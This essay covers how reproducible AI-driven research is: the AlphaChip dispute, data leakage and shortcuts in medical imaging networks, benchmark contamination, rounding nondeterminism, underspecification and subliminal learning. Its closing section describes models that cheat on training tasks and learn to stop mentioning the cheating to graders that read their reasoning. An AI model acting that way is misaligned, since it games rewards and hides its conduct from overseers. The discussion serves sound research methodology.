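*Nature* added a note in September 2023 saying it was investigating the article. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by Google's team. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's message saying that there was "little that actually needs correcting". The quoted passage doesn't show whether anyone reran the search. Meanwhile, an expert retracted a *Nature* commentary praising the work, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Markov maintained that none of the major concerns had been addressed.

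Several facts are no longer in dispute. The 2023 attempt used no pre-training and far fewer collecting processes. Two parts of Google's software came as compiled files, although Google's team still calls the method fully open-source because its learning code is readable. The confidential blocks have still not been made public.

Nobody outside Google can determine how the original method compared with well-tuned annealing on those blocks. The unpublished study from inside Google favoured annealing. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov co-wrote it, and a company committee found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. They also report a blind comparison on 20 blocks, in which their method beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with ties on the rest. They say the vendors' standard licence agreements prohibit public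 comparisons with such tools. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google for benchmark results and did not receive any.

Google says that a second team inside the company reran the original code, then rebuilt the method, and obtained the published results both times. This is useful evidence that the results did not come from a simple programming error, but it is less useful to outsiders, who have neither the blocks nor a detailed report. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction from outside Google.

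López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend that authors with confidential material base their main conclusion on experiments they can share, and add the confidential results as a supplement. For Google, this would have meant basing its main conclusion on open designs such as Ariane and presenting its own chips as further examples.

### Products that outsiders can check without the search

Outsiders who have the product can check a product claim without repeating the search. Cheng and colleagues published their layouts, so anyone with a licence for the same design software can measure the wiring. Google's layouts are secret, but the company has manufactured chips with them. Goldie and colleagues count 10 layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Google has little reason to put bad layouts into expensive chips, so this is good evidence that the layouts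 work, though it doesn't show that annealing would have done worse.

Mathematical proofs are easier to check than chips. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with machine-checked proofs. Anyone can run the checker on such a proof without access to the model. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, regardless of how the model found it.

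A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero. If a formal version of a conjecture fails to exclude zero, someone may prove or refute it for a reason unrelated to the original conjecture. Manuscripts without a machine-checked proof need ordinary refereeing.

A correct proof also doesn't confirm any claim about the method used to find it. Readers can't tell from the proof how many problems OpenAI tried, what each attempt cost, what hints people gave, whether the training data contained a similar argument, or whether the theorem is new.

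Georgiev and colleagues give a fuller account of one example. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem about Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) over finite number systems. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction was correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a Lean proof. The Lean proof lets readers accept the result without trusting any of the three systems, though they still have to trust the authors about which system contributed what.

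### When nobody can rerun the search

Readers need evidence that somebody using the method again would get similar results. Requiring an exact rerun may be unrealistic when the search is random, expensive and dependent on a closed model, since the company can withdraw the model and outsiders may not be able to afford enough runs. López-Ibáñez and colleagues point out that a conclusion that holds only for particular random seeds has little value anyway.

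Georgiev and colleagues expect their results to be "fully reproducible with the information given and enough experiments", despite the randomness of the search. They also announced a public repository of their problems and code. But AlphaEvolve is not public, so outsiders have to use a rebuilt version such as OpenEvolve. OpenEvolve may fail on a problem because of its search method, language model or budget, so a failure is not evidence that AlphaEvolve's result was false.

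Readers can answer some questions from an archive of the original run, without rerunning the search. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-evolution system that stores every program submitted for scoring, including those that fail, along with its result and a short description by the language model. A typical run in the paper's first experiments produced 90 such programs. A reader with that archive could rescore them all with a corrected evaluator, or find out when the winning idea first appeared.

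The archive, however, is an incomplete record of the search. The model may run up to ten experiments of its own before each submission, or as many as 900 in a run, and these do not count as submissions. When the conversation becomes too long, the software also replaces it with a summary. A full record would include the original conversation and the experiments.

Even a full record of a run can't show how the search would have gone with another prompt, or whether the team discarded other runs. López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend publicly registering a study's plan before the study begins. If the plan specifies 20 runs, readers can notice when the authors publish only 12 archives.

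Releasing the evaluator lets other people test their own methods on the same task and look for flaws in the scoring. López-Ibáñez and colleagues also want authors to publish the solutions, not only the scores, with a separate checker simple enough for readers to trust. Readers can then check the product claim without relying on the original evaluator, but they learn little more about the search that produced the solutions.

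Small independent reruns test the method. For the first autocorrelation inequality, Georgiev and colleagues found that many runs with a cheap language model could beat the published bound for a few dollars in model fees. Outsiders could afford to repeat this experiment many times if they had the system. The cheap model could not find the most elaborate Nikodym sets, though, so a small rerun that fails on a hard problem does not refute the method. Peng and colleagues released their code and limited their main comparison to five runs per method on each of three inexpensive models, so others can repeat it at its original size.

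The costs in the chip dispute were moderate too. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues give, adapting Google's pre-trained network to one large design cost about 2,100 dollars, compared with 36 dollars for annealing. They could not repeat the original pre-training because they did not have Google's 20 blocks, so the released network was the only practical way to test the pre-trained method.

A rerun that uses less computing power is open to the objection Google's team raised in 2023, that its critics had used too little. Authors can prevent much of this argument by publishing a reduced version of their experiment, with its computing budget, expected score and normal variation between runs. Google's published score for Ariane partly served this purpose by letting Cheng and colleagues check their setup before they compared methods.

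## Accidental regularities in the data

Anyone who reruns a search on its original data also reuses any accidental regularities in that data. Training a neural network favours weights that predict the labels people have attached to the data. If those labels happen to correlate with something irrelevant, such as the make of a scanner, the network can score well by recognising the scanner. The usual safeguard is a test set, a portion of the data kept out of training, but it offers no protection if it contains the same correlation as the training data.

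### Shortcuts and leakage

A *shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the collected data but not elsewhere. *Leakage* occurs when training or model selection uses information that would not be available once the model is deployed. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. People without a diagnosis don't take those drugs, so the study's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the model would find new cases.

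Hospital markers in X-rays illustrate the difference between a shortcut and leaked information. Technicians put a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. If one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, a network can raise its estimate of pneumonia whenever that hospital's token appears. The token leaks no information, since future X-rays will also contain tokens, but it is a shortcut because it is no longer associated with pneumonia at a third hospital.

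Radiologists draw arrows on an X-ray after they have found something, so a new patient's X-ray has none. A network that relies on these arrows benefits from leakage.

Whether a regularity counts as leakage can depend on the intended use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues mention chest tubes in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, and a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the lung's condition. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube, this is leakage. On a ward, the tube is visible and may predict the condition well, but the doctors already know about the collapsed lung.

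Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly, to include differences between hospitals. They acknowledge that earlier work did not, and argue that both problems come from accidental correlations and make models look better than they are. The narrower meaning is still useful because the two problems are found in different ways. Researchers can look for leakage in the narrower sense in the code that prepares and splits the data, and can often fix it by splitting the same data again. A shortcut is present in every random split, so finding it usually takes data from elsewhere or a close look at the pictures.

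### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. They trained neural networks of a standard design on the first two sources, separately and together, and tested them on new patients from all three. The table gives each network's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

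| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Both test sets pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A paper that had only the pooled data would have reported the network's score as 0.931, but the same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The pooled score is higher because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH, so knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps greatly in ranking the pooled X-rays.

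One can calculate how much it helps. Suppose a model ignores the picture and always ranks Mount Sinai above NIH. Let $p$ be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and $q$ the share of the other X-rays that do. The model ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and pairs from the same hospital count as half. This gives

$$\text{AUC} = p(1-q) + \tfrac12\bigl[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\bigr] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{p-q}{2}.$$

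From the overall pneumonia rates, $p$ is about 0.92 and $q$ about 0.20, so the AUC should be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model. A model could therefore achieve much of the apparent skill behind the AUC of 0.931 without using any information about the lungs.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens influenced it strongly, but it could identify the hospital without them, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95 per cent certainty. This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the same information, so they tested that with a controlled experiment. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5 per cent pneumonia overall, and varied only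 how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

At Indiana, the five networks rank in exactly the reverse of their order on the original hospitals' patients. Anyone who chose the network with the best score on the original test set would have picked the worst one for Indiana.

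The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of its 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia. The hospitals also labelled X-rays differently, and the Mount Sinai labels included pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Part of the drop between hospitals could therefore come from the labels. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the balanced network's scores in the controlled experiment were almost equal. The network trained on both hospitals also had the highest score at Indiana, so pooling the data was not itself a mistake, but presenting 0.931 as the score a new hospital could expect would have been.

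A network can learn shortcuts even when it is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1 per cent of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8 per cent from the emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments apart without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

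### COVID-19 from two sources

In the first months of the pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many took positive examples from one collection and negative examples from another, so every difference between the collections was perfectly correlated with the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup with 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH.

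The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance, presumably measured above the 0.5 that guessing achieves, on a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to be safer because its positive and negative cases came from one region. But networks trained on it also did badly on the first dataset. Simpler networks had the same problem. The problem also remained when networks were scored only on cases where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which makes it less likely that the two datasets merely defined the disease differently.

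To see what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues first used software that highlights influential parts of a picture. It often highlighted side markers, image edges and the arrows that occurred only in the collection from published figures. Such highlighting is suggestive but hard to verify, so they also changed the pictures. When they swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive picture and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This shows that the markers can determine the network's answer, though one pair of pictures can't show how often they do.

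A network that relied on patients' positions also kept that advantage in the Spanish test, because positions differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, though they did not measure that share directly. They rightly warn that testing at another site exposes only the shortcuts that fail there.

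DeGrave told Diagnostic Imaging that hospitals were unlikely to have used these networks, because doctors relied on laboratory tests to diagnose COVID-19. But *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason why the first year of such research produced no clinically usable models, and adds that more data doesn't necessarily help. More X-rays from the same two sources would contain the same differences.

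Researchers can also look for shortcuts before they train a model on the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each detect one known kind of shortcut, so a clean result rules out only those kinds. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

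### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for published reviews that had found leakage in research using machine learning. They sort the errors into eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score a model on the data they trained it on |
| Joint preparation | They fill in missing values before separating the test data |
| Joint choice of inputs | They keep the inputs that predict best in all the data, including the test data |
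| Duplicates | The same item is in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate inputs | Blood-pressure drugs help to predict high blood pressure |
| Wrong order in time | A model trained on later events predicts earlier ones |
| Related examples | Tissue images of the same patient are in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test data | A study of autism leaves out the borderline cases, which are the hardest |

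The last type, leaving out borderline cases, counts as leakage only in their broader sense. It gives the model no information it shouldn't have, but it makes the test easier than the real task.

Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted factors. Of 124 papers, 12 focused on predicting civil war, had a separate test set and came with complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four of the 12, the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models.

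In three of the four papers, the leak came from filling in missing values. If a country's income is missing for one year, researchers can estimate it from the rest of the table. If the estimate uses the test rows, or the column that records wars, the inputs can end up containing information about the answer. The fourth paper used inputs that were proxies for civil war. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

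Logistic regression had benefited from the leaks too, but the complex models picked up the accidental correlations more easily. Leakage can therefore change which method appears best, as well as inflate every score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) point out in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the preprint of the survey, that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers without the code. The same is probably true of many papers whose code was never shared. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a cancer study published in *Nature* in 2020 had been cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered its leakage.

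The 2023 survey counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The project's web page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gives the latest published count, from May 2024, as 648 papers in 30 fields. Neither number is an error rate, because the authors searched for reviews that reported problems. Some of those reviews examined only a single faulty paper, and one review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648. The true total is probably higher, since most reviews did not check any code. An affected paper's conclusion may still be true, perhaps in narrower circumstances than the paper claims.

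### A coding benchmark that models had seen

Language models learn from internet text, which can include the questions and answers of tests that people later give them. This form of leakage is called *contamination*. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was especially exposed because the human solutions had usually been public for years. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 public Python projects, and a model must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

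OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as the reasons.

At least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution with a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining seven had other faults.

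The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI selected because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. This selection favours flawed problems, since tests that reject correct solutions make a problem harder to solve. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Some of those may have the same fault if o3 remembered the required names. Others may have tests that are too lenient, like those that accepted GenProg's patches, and such problems would seldom appear in a sample of frequent failures.

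Flawed tests also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. If nobody could pass the 82 problems without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the software version in which that parameter had appeared.

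OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced solutions or exact details for some problems. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. In the clearest example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied the changed line of code and its position in the file when given only the problem's identifier.

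This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't establish how many, or how much their scores rose. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it published examples rather than a measured difference. A controlled test would compare two versions of a model, one trained with the problems and one without. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models, but they can compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training data ends, provided the two groups are equally difficult.

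OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Within eight months, scores on that benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. The scores alone don't show whether this rapid rise came from better models, contamination or both. OpenAI has since audited this benchmark for flaws too.

### What to report about the data

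A report should list every source of data with its dates, equipment and labelling method, and the number of positive and negative examples from each. For the COVID-19 networks, this list would have had one row with only positive cases and another with only negative ones, so readers would have seen the problem without any analysis. The report can also include the score of a model given only the source of each example, because a score of 0.931 looks much less impressive when that model scores 0.861.

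The report has to name the unit that the researchers kept together when they split the data, such as the patient, the hospital or the year. "We set aside 20 per cent of the images" leaves open whether images of the same patient are on both sides of the split. Preparing all the data together can leak information even if the split is careful, so the report should also state which steps came before the split and include the code. It should list each rule for excluding examples, with the reason for the rule and the number of examples excluded, because leaving out unclear cases raises the score.

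Authors should say which data influenced any decision. This includes any test set that helped to choose between two networks, whatever the paper calls it, and any public benchmark whose score a company tracks while it develops a model. Zech and colleagues used 70 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for training, 10 per cent to decide when to stop training, and 20 per cent only for the final scores. They also disclose that they had no analysis plan in advance and added the hospital-only comparison after outside reviewers had seen the work.

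Results on independently collected data are the best evidence for a scope claim, but readers need to know how independent the data is. Even new data from the same hospital can reveal a problem. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on a second set of X-rays from the same institution, collected over a partly later period, and the network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Data from another country can still share a shortcut with the training data, as the Spanish X-rays did. The report should describe what changed between the two datasets and what stayed the same, and give the number of positive cases and a confidence interval. With 39 positive cases at Indiana, the AUC of the network trained on both hospitals could plausibly have been between 0.745 and 0.885.

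Developers of a language model can at least state when the training data ends, when each test became public, and whether they searched the training data for the test's problems. Some benchmarks contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove pages containing the benchmark, and a report can say whether the developers used it. Having experts write problems privately for the test avoids much of the overlap between test and training data, as long as nobody later publishes the problems or trains on them.

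## What is different when the product is a neural network

Unlike most reports on evolved circuits, a report on a network has data sources to list. Several other claims about how networks differ from circuits and evolved programs suggest that a network needs a shorter record, but each is only partly true, and the exceptions affect what a report has to include. One such claim is that it should not matter which machine runs a network, because weights are only numbers.

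### Weights on different machines

Thompson's circuit made errors when it was moved to another region of the same chip. But a network's weights usually work on any suitable computer, because all computers multiply and add by nearly the same rules. Small differences remain because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and how they round can vary.

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network whose accuracy came partly from rounding. All its layers were linear, so each one only multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results. In exact arithmetic, a single layer can compute anything that a stack of such layers can, since $W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$. Ordinary networks avoid this limit by applying a non-linear function between layers, but this one had none.

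The network used a number format called float32, in which the smallest positive number with full precision is $m = 2^{-126}$, or about $10^{-38}$. TensorFlow, the software with which OpenAI built the network, replaced any smaller result with zero, except in matrix multiplications. The order of an addition can then change its result:

$$(2.5m - 1.6m) + m = 0 + m = m, \qquad 2.5m + (-1.6m + m) = 2.5m + 0 = 2.5m.$$

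OpenAI's code divides the values between layers by $2^{125}$, so a value $v$ becomes $2vm$, where $m = 2^{-126}$ is the smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number. If $v$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the result is smaller in magnitude than $m$ and becomes zero, while results from larger values remain nonzero. This acts as a non-linear function, although the description of the network doesn't include one.

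Ordinary gradient descent reached 92 per cent accuracy on new images of handwritten digits. It could not exploit the effect, because it calculates gradients from formulas in which the network is linear. OpenAI then used evolution strategies, a search that makes small random changes to the weights and measures the resulting scores. Like Thompson's search, it responds to what the machine does, and it reached 96.7 per cent. With software that keeps very small numbers, the same weights would form a truly linear network and presumably do worse, though OpenAI does not report testing this.

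OpenAI set up this case deliberately, and few networks work with numbers near $10^{-38}$. But ordinary rounding affects every language model in use. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A company that serves a language model processes many users' requests together in batches. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the size of a batch changes how the software splits long sums into blocks, and therefore the order of the additions. A different order can slightly change the total. If two possible next words are almost equally probable, that small change can decide between them, and everything after that word may change too. The same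 prompt can therefore produce different answers even when the software always picks the most probable word.

Many engineers had blamed differences between identical runs on parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a rebuttal by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that a language model's calculations usually contain no step that depends on this order. The company attributed the differences to batch size, which varies with the load on the server, whatever type of chip the server uses. Software that always splits the sums in the same way solves the problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), published by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs without this remedy and a complete match with it, with a computing overhead of about 34 per cent.

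Rounding can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so small differences in the answers change the weights, which leads to further differences. This may be why Google's chip-placement training was inconsistent even with a fixed random seed, although nobody has established it.

Weights still generally run on any hardware, so a report on a neural network needs much less hardware detail than a report on an evolved circuit. It should name the number format and software versions used for both training and testing. If a result depends on one particular output, such as a proof, the authors should publish that output, because running the same weights on the same prompt may not reproduce it.

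### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a large dataset often doesn't determine what a network learns, so two networks with the same training data and the same score may not be interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

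They introduce the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and $D$ the number of days a person stays infectious. At the beginning, when almost everybody can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data reveal only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, so both fit the early data equally well. The share of the population infected at the peak is

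$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}, \qquad R = \beta D,$$

which is 30 per cent for the first pair and 4.5 per cent for the second. If gradient descent fits the model, its starting point determines which forecast comes out.

In their main experiment on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks of a standard type to recognise objects in photographs. The networks differed only in the random seed. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, artificially damaged ones, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in unusual settings and positions.

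| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The 50 networks are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varies 24 times as much on pixelated ones. If that spread follows a bell curve, the best network should be about 11 points ahead of the worst. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly helps anyone find the best one, because it is only weakly correlated with accuracy on pixelated ones. Even on ordinary photographs, pairs of networks gave different answers for 16 per cent of the images on average.

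Several solutions fit the training data, and the random seed determines which one a network learns. A report on a single network can therefore miss this problem, however carefully it describes the data. A shortcut is different because every network trained on the same data is likely to use it.

The damaged photographs are an extreme test, and on ObjectNet the variation was small. But D'Amour and colleagues also found differences in systems closer to practical use. They trained ten networks to detect an eye disease from pictures of the retina, varying only the random start of the last stage of training. The networks' performance varied more on pictures from a new type of camera than on the standard test. In language models that judge how similar two sentences are, the seed affected how much a model relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between the models' associations and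 real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the models were about equally good at the task.

An evolutionary search can be underspecified too. Thompson's final population contained circuits with similar scores that did best in different regions of the chip. For neural networks, the remedy is to train several with different seeds and report each one's results on every test that matters for the intended use. Developers can rarely afford this for the largest models, but they can often vary the last stage of training, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the eye disease models.

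### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A description of the data may also not show what a model can learn from it. Developers increasingly train language models on text from other language models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from such text even if the text is unrelated to that preference. They called this *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

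In the basic experiment, a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but numbers. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining sequences. A control student trains on number sequences from a model that never received the instruction. When researchers ask both students for their favourite animal, in many cases the first names the teacher's favourite much more often than the control does.

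Nobody can rerun the main experiments exactly, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the models that Cloud and colleagues used. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment on two models with public weights, Qwen and Gemma, and saw the effect. When they tried politicians, the Qwen student of a Trump-loving teacher named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. But for some animals the preference fell instead of rising, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. Reading the data would not have revealed the preference. A simple statistical classifier could hardly distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers (an AUC of 0.53).

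Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the shared starting point. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \delta$ after a small change $\delta$. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the effect of each weight on each output. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its first step is $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

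$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ \ge\ 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. The argument doesn't work for a student with different starting weights, because it differs too much from the teacher for $J$ to describe both models. It also covers only teachers whose weights have changed. For teachers that only receive an instruction, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the instruction shifts the model's activations in a certain direction, and that the student learns to produce the same shift. Since these directions are partly specific to one model, the effect should be weaker between different models.

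In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition of a shared start with Pythia, a family of small language models with several versions that differ in starting weights and data order. They counted a run as successful if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median rise among successful runs, in points |
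|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The medians exclude unsuccessful runs, so the typical effect between unrelated models is smaller than 0.8 points.

The effect also applies to skills, not only to favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was better than the student at counting letters, and the student trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. In one setup, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose to 59.8 per cent, while a control student stayed at the original model's 26.6 per cent. A student from a different model family gained nothing from the same answers, although it could learn the skill from direct practice.

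In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning comes from a training method called LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. They found that the effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as its training, but in only 12.9 per cent without that instruction.

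Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reject the word "artifact" for subliminal learning. For each LoRA rank, they chose the learning rate (step size) that gave the strongest effect, and the effect then fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences, 87 per cent of a rank-1 student's answers named the teacher's favourite, cats, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. But more data also strengthened the effect, as did penalties on large weight changes, and they conclude that any method that restricts the student to simple changes can produce it. Because of how they chose the learning rates, their figures show how strong the effect can be rather than its usual strength. Tang and colleagues also obtained the effect in Pythia when they trained all the weights. The experiments contradict the claim that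 LoRA is necessary, but they support the warning from Nief and colleagues that the effect is sensitive to the training settings.

If a model wrote the data, the report should identify that model, including its version, instructions and any earlier fine-tuning, and state whether it shares an ancestor with the student. It should do the same for a model that only selected the data. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher passed a bias to the student just by choosing examples from an existing dataset. The report also has to give the training method with its rank and learning rate, the number of different examples, and the opening instruction. If a particular trait would be dangerous, the best evidence is a control student trained in the same way on data from a model without the trait.

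### Written reasoning as evidence

Unlike an evolved circuit, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, can supply part of the missing record. For instance, OpenAI used GPT-5.2's reasoning as evidence that the model had seen a benchmark problem before. How strong such evidence is depends on how the developers trained the model.

In reinforcement learning, the scores often come from graders that are also language models. If the graders can read the chain of thought, the search optimises that too. The model being trained may then learn to cheat less, or it may only learn to stop mentioning that it cheats. This is another evaluator flaw, because the designers want honest behaviour but the grader can only judge whether the text looks honest.

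A made-up example shows what this does to the evidence. Suppose that a model cheats on 10 per cent of tasks, mentions it in 90 per cent of those cases, and never mentions cheating when it is honest. If the reasoning looks clean, the probability that the model has cheated is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90} \approx 1.1\%.$$

If training has reduced the mentions to 30 per cent, replacing the second 0.10 with 0.70 in the same calculation gives 7.2 per cent. Clean text is then much weaker evidence against cheating, though an admission of cheating is still strong evidence of it. Readers therefore need to know about the training mainly when someone argues from the absence of suspicious reasoning.

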